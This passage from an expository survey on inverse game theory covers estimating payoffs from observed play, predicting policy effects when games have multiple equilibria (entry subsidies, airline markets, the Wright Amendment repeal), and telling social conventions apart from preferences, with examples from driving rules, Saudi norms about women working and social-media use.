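The kicker responds to more left dives by going left less often, and the goalkeeper responds to more left kicks by diving left more often. One response curve falls and the other rises, so they cross exactly once, at the game's only quantal response equilibrium. With v = 2 and t = 1, the kicker goes left 62.5% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 62.2% of the time. Larger zero-sum games also have a unique quantal response equilibrium.

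In a stag hunt both curves rise, and they can cross more than once. Freihaut and Ramponi's own numerical example is a stag hunt in which both hunters earn 3 if they hunt stag together, 1 if they hunt hare together, and 0 otherwise. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag earns 3p and hare earns 1 − p. When both hunters behave alike, an equilibrium must satisfy

ln(p/(1 − p)) = precision × (4p − 1).

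| Precision | Equilibrium probabilities of hunting stag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 2.8%, 13% and more than 99.9% |

The equilibrium is unique when the precision is below about 3.6, and there are three equilibria when it is above that. As the precision rises, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria, so high enough precision restores the multiplicity that the noise had removed.

Researchers can still infer payoffs when there are several equilibria, because the logistic formula holds in each of them. But pooling data from different equilibria can bias the estimates, as with the restaurants. If half of the villages are in the lowest equilibrium and half in the highest, hunters hunt stag 51.4% of the time overall. At a precision of 4, this rate implies that stag earns 0.01 more than hare on average, but it actually earns 1.06 more.

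### Recomputing the stag hunt example

Quantal response mainly gives Freihaut and Ramponi information about the size of payoff differences. In their example, the researcher knows that two hunters have the same payoffs, that the first has a precision of 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, and that the second has a precision of 1 and hunts stag 89% of the time.

With s and h as before (the gains from hunting stag rather than hare next to a stag hunter and next to a hare hunter), each hunter's log odds of hunting stag, divided by the precision, equal the average gain:

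0.89s + 0.11h = 2.53 and 0.78s + 0.22h = 2.09.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s − h = 4.0, so s is about 2.97 and h about −1.03. The true values are 3 and −1. (Freihaut and Ramponi print 2.58 and 2.14 on the right-hand sides, probably because they used unrounded probabilities. They also give the payoff from hare minus that from stag, next to a stag hunter, as 3, although their equations imply −3.)

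These differences rule out zero payoffs, game A, and game B, but they don't determine the payoff levels. If each hunter's payoffs from stag and hare were both 9 higher whenever the other hunted hare, the hunters would behave the same way, but each would earn 10 when both hunted hare and only 3 when both hunted stag.

The calculation works because the hunters differ in precision. If they had the same precision and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical. It also requires the researcher to know both precisions. Freihaut and Ramponi define their parameters as weights on entropy, which are the inverse of precisions, but their numbers only work as precisions. The table shows what a researcher would infer from the same behavior under different assumptions:

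| Assumed precision of hunters 1 and 2 | s | h | Inferred game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | Each wants to match the other |
| 1 and 1 | 0.4 | 7.9 | Stag is always better |
| 2 and 1 | −0.8 | 12.4 | Each wants to differ from the other |

The estimates are also imprecise because the two hunters face partners who behave almost alike. With 1,000 observations of each hunter, the standard errors would be about 0.4 for s and about 1.9 for h, so the researcher could not be confident that h is negative.

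### The rank condition in zero-sum games

Payoffs are easier to infer in zero-sum games, because both players' behavior depends on the same payoff table. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when this is enough to identify the payoffs. If the first player has m actions and the second has n, a quantal response equilibrium gives m − 1 equations from the first player's behavior and n − 1 from the second's. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs, too few to identify them without further restrictions.

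Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the weights are unique if and only if the equations have rank d, meaning that d of them are linearly independent. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

The penalty kick has two features and two equations. The goalkeeper's log odds are 0.50 and 2p − 1 is 0.25, so v is 2, and substituting this into the kicker's equation gives t = 1. But if neither side were stronger for the kicker, both players would choose left exactly half the time. The goalkeeper's equation would then be 0 = v × 0, which holds for every v. However many kicks the researcher observed, they would learn that t is 0 but nothing about v. For such cases, Liao and colleagues construct confidence sets designed to contain every reward that fits.

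This approach relies heavily on the zero-sum assumption, which does not suit every application. Liao and colleagues suggest using their framework to study pricing algorithms that may learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Two sellers who do this both gain, so their game is not zero-sum.

Freihaut and Ramponi reach a similar result for symmetric zero-sum games by assuming that each reward is the sum of a term for one player's action and a term for the other's. This assumption identifies the terms up to a constant, but it rules out interaction effects, so a player's best action never depends on what the other does.

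*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* does not need to assume a zero-sum game, because a leader commits to a strategy before the follower responds. The follower's logistic response to a given strategy is unique whatever the payoffs are, so there is no equilibrium to select. A rank condition still limits how many weights the responses to one leader strategy can identify.

### Unknown precision

Liao and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the players' precision. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop this assumption for zero-sum games. Behavior in their model depends only on the ratio of payoffs to the temperature, where the temperature is 1 divided by the precision. A careful kicker with little at stake can therefore behave like a careless one with a lot at stake. For example, v = 2 and t = 1 at a temperature of 1 produce the same kick probabilities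 as v = 20 and t = 10 at a temperature of 10.

Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the payoff weights in advance. They first estimate the ratio of weights to temperature by least squares, then rescale this estimate to the assumed size, which also gives the temperature. They prove that the solution is unique if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. The estimation errors shrink at the usual rate as the sample grows.

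But a researcher cannot tell from the data whether the assumed size is right. If the true size is 5 and the true temperature is 2, a researcher who assumes a size of 1 will estimate a temperature of 0.4, but will still get the relative weights of the features right. In simulations with 20 actions per player and eight features, Virk and colleagues varied the assumed size from a tenth to ten times the true one, and the error in the relative weights stayed small throughout.

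The method also assumes that both players have the same temperature. Fixing the size of the payoffs cannot correct an error in this assumption. In the stag hunt example, the same error turned a coordination game into one where stag is always better.

### Data that are not quite in equilibrium

Real observations rarely match an equilibrium exactly, so a method that requires an exact match may find no payoffs that fit, or absurd ones. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) propose adding up, for each observation, the most that each player could have gained by changing only their own action. They then choose the payoffs that minimize the average of these sums.

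Suppose that in the entry example a researcher knows that u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0.4 in 100 markets, and that competition lowers both firms' payoffs by the same unknown amount d. Firm 1 enters alone in every market, but one record wrongly shows both firms entering. The 99 correct records require d to be at least 0.4, since otherwise firm 2 would have entered. The wrong record requires d to be at most 0.3, so no value fits all the data. Minimizing the total missed gain gives d = 0.4, the smallest value that fits the correct records, while the true value is 0.5.

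The researcher has to compute only each player's best response, not an equilibrium. If payoffs are weighted sums of known features, the loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The weights are again identified only up to scale, so the researcher must normalize them, for example by making them sum to 1.

In a simulated market with 20 firms selling in seven places, Feik and colleagues found that their method remained accurate with noisy data, while an older method based on first-order conditions gave degenerate estimates. They also proved that a small loss implies a small prediction error, but only under a condition that makes the equilibrium unique.

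The stag hunt shows why the condition matters. If some villages hunt stag and others hunt hare, the true payoffs give a loss of zero in every village, so pooling the villages does not raise the loss. But the researcher cannot predict from a loss of zero what a new village will hunt. Nor does a loss of zero identify the payoffs, because every pair with s at least 0 and h at most 0, including s = h = 0, gives the same loss.

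### Inferring which equilibrium occurred

A researcher can also estimate the equilibrium together with the payoffs, as Bajari and colleagues did for highway contractors. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) does this for games with two players and two actions each. If both players want to match, the set of correlated equilibria has five corners, and every correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of them. Two corners are the pure equilibria, one is the mixed equilibrium, and in the other two the players use a signal that rules out one kind of mismatch. The researcher estimates the five weights and the payoffs together by maximum likelihood.

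The data may not be able to separate the weights from the payoffs. Four outcomes supply three independent shares, but the unknowns are four independent weights and, for each player, the ratio of s to −h. Suppose two hunters hunt stag together on 40% of days, hare together on 40%, and different animals on 20%, with each hunter equally often the one who hunts stag alone. Two explanations that fit perfectly are:

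| Ratio of s to −h | Stag equilibrium | Hare equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

Both have the same likelihood, so only an assumption about the payoffs, such as a short list of features, can decide between them.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also study players who repeatedly respond to each other's last action with logistic errors. As in the model of Yu, Song and Ermon, the long-run distribution is unique, but the players move simultaneously rather than in turns. For example, in the first section's stag hunt with a precision of 4, hunters who take turns hunt different animals 1.8% of the time. Hunters who move simultaneously do so half the time, because after a mismatch each usually switches to what the other just did, so they mismatch again.

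## Predicting behavior after payoffs are estimated

In economics, a counterfactual is a prediction of what players will do under changed conditions, such as a new tax, a merger or a new law. In a game, such a prediction is uncertain in two ways. Payoff uncertainty arises because several payoffs may fit the observed play. Selection uncertainty arises because the game may have several equilibria under the new conditions even if its payoffs are known exactly, and the researcher has not yet seen which one the players will settle on.

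### A subsidy in the entry example

Suppose the government in the entry example pays each firm 0.2 for entering a market. A lone entrant then earns between −0.8 and 1.2, instead of between −1 and 1. The researcher knows only that the costs of competition lie on the curve between (0.375, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.375). The possible outcomes at three points on the curve are:

| Possible outcomes with the subsidy | d₁ = 0.375, d₂ = 0.6 | d₁ = d₂ = 0.5 | d₁ = 0.6, d₂ = 0.375 |
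|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Only firm 1 alone | 36.4% | 32.75% | 29.6% |
| Only firm 2 alone | 29.6% | 32.75% | 36.4% |
| Either firm alone | 5.6% | 6.25% | 5.6% |
| Both enter | 12.4% | 12.25% | 12.4% |

The share of markets with both firms is almost certain. It equals (1.2 − d₁)(1.2 − d₂)/4, and multiplying out gives

(1.2 − d₁)(1.2 − d₂) = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + 0.2 × [(1 − d₁) + (1 − d₂)] + 0.04.

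The data fix the first term at 0.25, and the sum in square brackets varies only between 1 and 1.025 along the curve, so the share is between 0.1225 and 0.124. A government can predict how many markets will gain service and what the subsidy will cost. The share of markets without an entrant falls from 25% to 16%, and the government pays about 0.19 per market.

The share of markets where firm 1 is alone is much less certain. It could be as low as about 0.296, if the costs are 0.6 for firm 1 and 0.375 for firm 2 and firm 2 wins every contested market, or as high as 0.42, if the costs are reversed and firm 1 wins every contested market. The share was about 0.344 before the subsidy, so the researcher cannot say whether the subsidy will raise or lower it. Learning that both costs are 0.5 would narrow the range to between 0.3275 and 0.39, which is still about half as wide as the original range.

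A subsidy to both firms can drive one of them out. Suppose firm 1 serves a market where u₁ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.35. With the subsidy, firm 2 can earn 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 by entering alongside firm 1. Firm 1 would then earn 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it leaves.

### Assumptions about the new equilibrium

One way to handle uncertainty about selection is to apply the estimated selection rule to the new conditions. In the example, the data imply a different selection rule for each point on the curve. If firm 1 keeps the share of contested markets it has at a given point, it will be alone in 0.33375 + 0.05d₂ of all markets, which is between 0.3525 and 0.364. This range is about a tenth as wide as the earlier one. The approach assumes that the policy does not affect selection. That assumption would fail if, for example, the government processed firm 1's applications first and so let it enter first.

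Another response is to assume that each market moves to the equilibrium nearest its old one, because a firm that is already there stays as long as it makes money. At the true costs of 0.5, 6.25% of markets are contested after the subsidy. Before the subsidy, either firm could have been the entrant in 2.25% of all markets, and only one firm could have entered in another 3%. In both groups, the firm that was there stays. The remaining 1% had no entrant, and their two new equilibria are equally near, so firm 1 is alone in between 35.4% and 36.4% of all markets.

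On average, this agrees with carrying the coin toss over, which gives 35.9%. The two assumptions differ in individual markets, because tossing the coin again would replace the established firm in about 2.6% of all markets. Staying near the old equilibrium is more plausible when firms have sunk money into a market, and it is of little help in predicting what happens in markets that open for the first time.

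A researcher who doesn't want to make either assumption can report bounds over all equilibria. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, develop a general version of the table above. For each payoff value that fits the data, they compute the set of possible outcomes at each draw of the shocks, which gives one column. Together, the columns describe both kinds of uncertainty, and the paper adds a Bayesian treatment of sampling error. The method can also predict profits or welfare and handle a change in the set of players.

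Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, combines estimation and prediction in one step. In the entry example, the researcher treats the future share of markets with firm 1 alone as another unknown parameter, like d₁ and d₂. To test a value such as 40%, the researcher checks whether the shocks, the old outcomes and the new outcomes can have a joint distribution that satisfies every condition. The old outcomes must be equilibria and match the data, the new outcomes must be equilibria with the subsidy, and firm 1 must be alone in 40% of the new outcomes. With uniform shocks, 40% meets these conditions but 45% does not. The researcher could also add the condition that established firms stay where they can.

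Li's approach doesn't require a full distribution for the shocks. The researcher can assume only certain conditions on averages, or that each shock has a median of zero. Predicting profits is then difficult, because firm 1's entry shows only that its payoff is at least zero. Nothing limits how large the payoff could be, so a few enormous payoffs could make the average arbitrarily high. Earlier proofs that the support-function test finds the sharp set don't cover such cases. Li proves that the test still finds the sharp set, except for values that no reliable test could rule out in a finite sample.

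The proof requires the researcher to state separately any condition that must hold in every market, including one implied by a condition on an average. For example, if the average number of firms that regret their decision is zero, then no firm ever regrets its decision, because the number cannot be negative. Li shows that treating such a condition as an ordinary average can make the bounds much wider than necessary.

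### Predicting from markets that already have the new conditions

If the government had already paid the subsidy in some randomly chosen markets, the researcher could look at what happened there without estimating d₁ or d₂. Labor economists call this kind of prediction a decomposition and use it, for example, to estimate how wages would be distributed under a different minimum wage. Canen and Song ask when it is valid in a game, where extrapolating old behavior could fail because players may change their strategies in response to the policy.

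Canen and Song prove that the prediction equals the equilibrium prediction under these conditions:

- The policy changes only a part of the payoffs that all players observe, and this part tells a player nothing more about the others' private shocks.
- The new payoff conditions already occur in the data.
- If the possible equilibrium outcomes at given covariates and shocks are the same before and after the policy, so are the probabilities of selecting them.

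The researcher must also be able to separate the effect of the policy variable from that of the unobserved shocks, for instance because the variable is independent of the shocks.

The entry example with private shocks shows why the first condition matters. Each firm enters when its u is above 0.2. Suppose every firm's private u rises by 0.2. A researcher who kept the 0.2 threshold would predict that half of the firms enter. But the firms know that their rivals' payoffs have risen too, so they expect more competition, the threshold rises to 0.24, and 48% enter. If the increase came from a public subsidy that some earlier markets had received, entry in those markets would already have been 48%.

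When the policy creates conditions outside past experience, Canen and Song provide bounds. Suppose past subsidies were spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and the government raises each by 0.2. A third of the markets still have a subsidy of at most 0.3, so the researcher can predict their behavior from the data. The data don't show how the other two thirds would behave, so the bounds on any outcome are 67 percentage points apart. If no market had ever received a subsidy, the bounds would run from 0 to 100%. The entry model gave a range of 12 points for firm 1 alone because it includes an assumption about how payoffs respond to a subsidy.

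The last condition on the list deals with selection uncertainty. Most researchers who carry over a selection rule, or always choose the same extreme equilibrium, already make this assumption. Canen and Song consider it reasonable for small changes, such as the 10% increase in market size in Jia's study of discount chains. In their simulations of a two-firm game, the errors in predicted entry stayed below 0.03 when the selection rule changed only mildly and few markets had several equilibria. Larger changes in the rule caused larger errors and could push the true entry rate outside the bounds, especially after a small policy change, because the bounds are narrow then.

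The method cannot predict the effects of a merger or of a new option, because past data contain no behavior by the merged firm and no choices of that option.

### Using a different solution concept for prediction

The kind of equilibrium that fits the data may not be suitable for prediction. Kline and Tamer allow the two to differ, partly because a policy may create a game that has no pure equilibrium. Consider again the discount shop that gains 0.5 from the department store, which loses 0.5 to it. If u₁ is −0.2 and u₂ is 0.6, the only equilibrium is for both to open. A tax of 0.3 on the department store lowers u₂ to 0.3, which gives the earlier market that had no pure equilibrium. A researcher who had seen only markets like the untaxed one would have had no reason to consider randomized strategies.

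Competition alone can have the same effect when there are more than two firms. Kline and Tamer describe an odd number of firms in a circle, each of which wants to enter exactly when the next one stays out. Suppose there are three firms. If firm 1 enters, firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 enters, which means firm 1 should have stayed out. Assuming that firm 1 stays out also leads to a contradiction.

Firms also need time to learn what their rivals will do under new rules. A researcher could estimate payoffs from long-established markets using Nash equilibrium, and predict the first year after a reform using only rationalizability, which doesn't require firms to anticipate each other correctly. In the subsidy example with costs of 0.5, all four outcomes are possible in contested markets under rationalizability. The share of all markets with both firms could be from 12.25% to 18.5%, while Nash equilibrium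 in pure strategies gives exactly 12.25%.

### The repeal of the Wright Amendment

The Wright Amendment was a 1979 law that limited flights from Dallas Love Field to destinations in Texas and some neighboring states. Ciliberto and Tamer used their airline estimates to predict the effect of repealing it. They simulated entry in the markets out of Love Field with the law in place, then set the variable for the law to zero and simulated entry again.

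The predicted probability that a market had no service fell by 0.64 in every equilibrium, because the estimates imply that airlines lower one another's profits. For individual airlines, the reported figure is the largest increase in the probability of entry that any equilibrium would allow. For Southwest, this was 0.474 at the best estimate and between 0.448 and 0.485 across all the payoffs in the estimated set. Uncertainty about payoffs therefore mattered little within this specification. Uncertainty about which equilibrium would be selected mattered more, since a maximum does not show how little Southwest might enter. Canen and Song read the result for American as a range from 0 to almost 50% of markets.

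Each of these maxima is the increase in the upper bound for one particular combination of airlines, not for an airline's total entry, because the upper bounds for different combinations cannot all be reached at once. The maxima also depend on the specification. When Ciliberto and Tamer assumed that the airlines' shocks were independent, the figure for Southwest fell to 0.270, though they describe the two sets of results as very similar except for low-cost carriers.

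Congress's restrictions ended fully in 2014, so Canen and Song could compare predictions with what happened. They applied the decomposition method to the original data from before the repeal, once with a linear model and once with a flexible one, and measured actual entry in 81 markets in 2015:

| Change in the share of markets served | Maximum, Ciliberto and Tamer | Decomposition, linear | Decomposition, flexible | Actual |
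|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.463 | −0.030 | 0.128 | −0.04 |
| Delta | 0.499 | −0.023 | 0.174 | 0.46 |
| Southwest | 0.474 | 0.508 | 0.451 | 0.471 |
| United | 0.147 | −0.009 | 0.043 | 0 |

The decomposition predicted Southwest's entry well, and the linear version also did well for American and United. Both versions predicted Delta's entry poorly. Canen and Song suggest that this may be because Delta took over Northwest in the meantime, and their method does not cover mergers. The definition of a market in the data may also have contributed. Delta flies from Love Field only to Atlanta, but each destination that passengers reach by changing planes there counts as a separate market.

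The successes are also less decisive than they look. The method needs unrestricted routes that otherwise resemble those from Love Field. Canen and Song left out the variable that marks Dallas markets because it overlapped heavily with the restriction, and assumed it did not matter once they controlled for the other variables. The agreement that ended the law also reduced the number of gates at Love Field, and neither prediction included this change. Ciliberto and Tamer presented their results as short-run predictions because their model takes each airline's network as given.

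### A merger that changes who competes

Merger studies usually predict prices while holding the set of competitors fixed. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2015), in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, let that set change by modeling how airlines choose which markets to serve and then set prices there. They estimated the model from US data for the second quarter of 2012, without assuming an equilibrium selection rule, and simulated a merger of American and US Airways that lowers the merged airline's costs.

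Prices rose in the simulation. American entered about 10% more markets, and Southwest lowered its prices and also entered more markets. The other airlines' entry did not change significantly. An analysis that held the set of competitors fixed would have missed these responses.

Accounting for airlines' entry decisions also changed the estimated payoffs. Airlines choose markets that suit them, so the markets where we see an airline are not a random sample. A conventional estimate put the average markup at about $42 per ticket, while Ciliberto and colleagues found roughly $74 to $79.

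The model does not fit the data closely enough for the size of the merger effects to be reliable. It predicts that Southwest serves 14% to 22% of markets, but Southwest served 35%. Where American was the only airline, the simulated price was between $157 and $181, compared with $297 in the data.

### Subsidies in games that unfold over time

Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, measured how often it remains uncertain which equilibrium firms will play after a policy. Their model has two identical firms that can enter and leave a market. Each firm can act only at random moments, so the two never move at the same time. Entering has a cost, leaving recovers some of the investment, and a private shock affects every decision.

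A search for equilibria at 100 million combinations of parameters found only one in 96.7% of cases. Multiple equilibria occurred in 16% of cases where the market was profitable for one firm but not for two, the firms discounted the future at standard rates, and they could decide reasonably often. Nearly all games with several equilibria had exactly three. In two of these, one firm is in the market more often than the other, and the firms swap roles between the two equilibria. In the third, the firms behave alike, but this equilibrium is unstable, meaning that repeatedly computing the firms' best responses from a nearby starting point leads away from it.

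The researchers then introduced an entry subsidy in 10,000 games that had several equilibria before the subsidy. They measured the subsidy on the same scale as the private shocks:

| Entry subsidy | Games that still have several equilibria | Median gap in the share of time with both firms, all equilibria | Same gap, stable equilibria only | Median gap in firm 1's share of time in the market, stable equilibria only |
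|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.129 | 0 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.132 | 0 | 0.802 |
| 1.0 | 53% | 0.137 | 0 | 0.804 |

The gaps are differences between the highest and lowest predictions for each game that still has several equilibria. The percentages in the second column would be far lower for a random sample of games, since most games have only one equilibrium to begin with.

A larger subsidy leaves fewer games with several equilibria because it makes entry less of a commitment. When entering is expensive and leaving recovers little, a firm in the market will probably stay, so its rival has a reason to stay out. Blevins and Jeong also tried a subsidy that makes the cost of entry fully recoverable on exit. Among the games that needed a positive subsidy for full recovery, the search found a single equilibrium in 78%. In 61%, a formula that uses only the strength of competition, the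 frequency of decisions and the discount rate guaranteed in advance that the equilibrium was unique. A researcher can check this formula before making a prediction, and if it holds, there is no uncertainty about which equilibrium the firms will play.

Predictions about market structure hardly depend on which stable equilibrium occurs, because the two stable equilibria are the same except that the two identical firms swap roles. The swap changes which firm is in the market, but not how often both are. Predictions about which firm survives depend heavily on the equilibrium, since in the typical game the share of time that firm 1 is in the market differs by about 80 percentage points between the two equilibria.

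Blevins and Jeong warn that this need not hold for firms that differ. If one firm has lower costs, the market may have two firms more often when that firm is the usual incumbent than when its rival is. The result holds in the entry example even if the firms differ, because every contested market there has one entrant, whichever firm it is. Airlines are not identical, and the number serving a market can depend on the equilibrium. In the specification that Ciliberto and Tamer used for their main Wright Amendment results, about 35% of markets had equilibria that differed in the number of airlines.

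The software can also determine which equilibrium is used without the researcher noticing. Blevins and Jeong show that when a standard solution method starts from the same values for both firms, it can only reach an equilibrium in which they behave alike. In almost all of their games with several equilibria, this is the unstable one. A researcher who predicted the effect of a subsidy this way would typically misstate the share of time with both firms present by about 0.13, even with the correct payoffs.

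Uncertainty about payoffs does not always affect predictions. Suppose that entering a market cost b more, firms recovered b more when they left, and firms in the market earned extra profit each period equal to the interest on b. Firms would behave as before, so the data cannot determine b. The predicted effect of a fixed subsidy is the same for every b, but the effect of halving entry costs depends on b.

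### Rewards learned in one environment and used in another

Machine-learning researchers face both uncertainties when they infer a reward from agents' behavior in one environment and use it to train new programs in another. The reward may be wrong for situations the original agents never encountered, as earlier sections showed. But suppose a researcher has learned the stag hunt's payoffs exactly from a village that hunts stag, and uses them in a forest where hares are more plentiful and a hare hunter earns 1.5 instead of 1.

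Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both still equilibria, and the starting point of training acts as the selection rule. Programs that begin by copying the villagers continue to hunt stag, because stag earns 2 next to a stag hunter. Programs that begin by choosing at random meet a stag hunter half the time, so stag earns them 1 on average and hare earns 1.5, and they learn to hunt hare. Both groups have the correct reward and no program could gain by deviating alone, but programs in the first group earn 2 and those in the second earn 1.5.

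Economists' ways of handling multiple equilibria have counterparts in training agents on the estimated payoffs. Starting training from the observed agents' behavior is similar to assuming that play stays near the old equilibrium. Training many times from different starting points and reporting the range of outcomes is similar to computing bounds, but the range could be too narrow because training may never reach some equilibria.

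Predictions also depend on the solution concept. In the previous section's stag hunt, there was one quantal response equilibrium when players often erred and three when they rarely did. A researcher could therefore learn the correct reward from people who often err without having to select among equilibria, but face that problem after giving the same reward to programs that rarely err.

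## Mistaking conventions for preferences

A researcher who mistakes a village's habit of hunting hare for a preference may wrongly predict how the villagers would respond to a reform and whether they would welcome it.

### What a convention is

The standard definition comes from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. *David Lewis On Convention*, a critical essay, summarizes it as a regularity in behavior that preferences and expectations sustain and that has a possible alternative. Lewis's full definition requires that people follow the regularity and expect one another to do so. It also includes two conditions on their preferences:

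- If almost everyone follows the regularity, each person prefers that the others follow it too.
- If almost everyone followed the alternative, each person would prefer that the others followed the alternative.

All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that not every regularity is a convention. We all eat and sleep, for example, but we would do both whatever others did.

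*Convention for One Thought* (2026) illustrates the idea with two drivers playing the earlier game of choosing the same side of the road. The game's two pure equilibria correspond to Lewis's conventions.

Both conditions concern what people prefer given what others do. They don't determine which regularity people would rather have, so a group can follow a convention that all its members like less than the alternative, as the hare village does.

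### What driving on the right reveals

A driver's four payoffs can be written as follows:

| | Others drive on the right | Others drive on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps right | w | y |
| Driver keeps left | x | z |

In a country where everyone drives on the right, a researcher might reason like this:

1. Everyone drives on the right.
2. A driver therefore does at least as well on the right as on the left when others drive on the right, so w ≥ x.
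3. Drivers therefore prefer driving on the right.

The error is in the third step, which drops the condition about the others. The data bound the difference between w and x, but the question of which convention drivers prefer is about w and z. All three of these sets of payoffs fit:

| Drivers' view of the conventions | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right is better | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
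| Left is better | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

More data of the same kind would not show whether w exceeds z. Observing a country that drives on the left adds only that z ≥ y. If drivers erred according to the logistic formula, their mistakes would reveal the sizes of w − x and z − y, but not w − z. No driver can choose which side everyone else uses, so no driver's choice compares w with z.

The size of w − x is misleading too. Driving on the left when everyone else keeps right risks a head-on collision, so drivers would pay a great deal to avoid it. A researcher who mistook this willingness to pay for a taste would conclude that people strongly prefer the right side of the road, even though the same drivers keep left when they arrive in Britain.

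### Sweden's change of side

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway, and the whole country switched on September 3, 1967.

The referendum asked which side everyone should drive on, a preference that driving behavior cannot reveal. But voters were choosing whether to change sides, and changing has costs, such as new road signs, new buses and a period of confusion. Suppose a voter's payoff is 10 if everyone drives on the left and 11 if everyone drives on the right, and the change costs 3. This voter would vote against the change, because 11 − 3 is less than 10. After the change, the voter would also vote against changing back, because 10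 − 3 is less than 11.

The result therefore fits both voters who simply liked the left and voters who would have chosen the right if they had been starting afresh. The referendum shows that, for most voters, z was greater than w minus the cost of changing. This is more than traffic data could show, but it does not establish how those voters ranked the two conventions.

The smooth adoption of the new rule adds little evidence about drivers' preferences, because once others kept right, each driver had a strong reason to do the same, whatever he or she thought of the change.

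### Saudi husbands and women's work

To separate a convention from a preference, researchers need to measure what people want independently of what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. Only 4% of the young married men in a national survey had a wife working outside the home. Someone who inferred payoffs from these households' behavior would probably conclude that most husbands object to their wives working.

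The main experiment took place in Riyadh in October 2017 with 500 married men aged 18 to 35. Each session had 30 men from the same part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. About three quarters guessed too low.

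Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true numbers. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the numbers, 23% chose the service. Seeing the numbers raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. Wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, compared with 6%) and to have interviewed for one (about 6%, compared with 1%). The study was too small to detect a change in employment.

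Men might have claimed to support women's work because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check this, Bursztyn and co-authors gave half of about 1,500 men in a national online survey a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Some men's lists included the statement about women's work and others' did not, so the difference in average count between the two groups shows what share agreed with it without revealing any one man's view. By this method, support was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

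We can think of a husband's payoff from letting his wife work as his own view of it minus the disapproval he expects. His behavior reveals only whether the total is positive. The experiment changed the disapproval husbands expected by correcting their beliefs about other men, and some husbands then chose differently.

Even so, about two thirds of the informed men took the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, and a man can think that women should be allowed to work without wanting it in his own family. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's employment, but the patterns differed markedly for questions about its effect on the family. Misjudging what others think explains some of the behavior, but the experiment doesn't show how many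 wives would work if every husband knew the others' opinions.

Women responded to the same information. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Without further information, only 18% chose the malls. Telling women that 82% of young married men supported women working raised this share by 15 percentage points.

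Unlike a driving convention, the Saudi custom rested partly on a mistaken belief about other people's opinions, so information alone could weaken it. Drivers would keep right even if they learned that everyone else would rather drive on the left, because they would still expect others to do the same.

### Paying to quit alone or together

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that directly measured the difference between two collective outcomes. College students answered questions about TikTok and Instagram, and their answers had real financial consequences. The usual way to value such a service is to ask how much someone would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else continues, which corresponds to w − x in the driving game. The researchers also asked students to value an outcome in which the other students quit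 too.

The 2023 working paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues put the average payment that a user would need for leaving TikTok alone for four weeks at $59. The average user would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave it. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. If we set the payoff of the current situation to zero, the students' payoffs are:

| | Everyone stays | Student leaves alone | Everyone leaves |
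|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 0 | −$59 | +$28 |
| Instagram | 0 | −$47 | +$10 |

A student who has left TikTok is therefore $87 better off if the others have left too. The others' use makes staying away worse, and the usual measure counts this harm as a benefit of the service. That measure is positive for both platforms but becomes negative when the effect on non-users is included.

Students might value a collective break of a few weeks without wanting the platforms to disappear for good, and college students may depend on one another's posts more than older users do. But the two answers differ in sign, and data on app use could not have revealed this, because people who spend hours a day on an app may still prefer a world without it.

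### Footbinding and genital cutting as marriage conventions

The same reasoning has shaped efforts to end two harmful customs. Mackie (1996) argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that Chinese footbinding and the most severe form of female genital cutting were conventions of the marriage market. Parents bound their daughters' feet, even when they opposed the custom, because men expected to marry women with bound feet.

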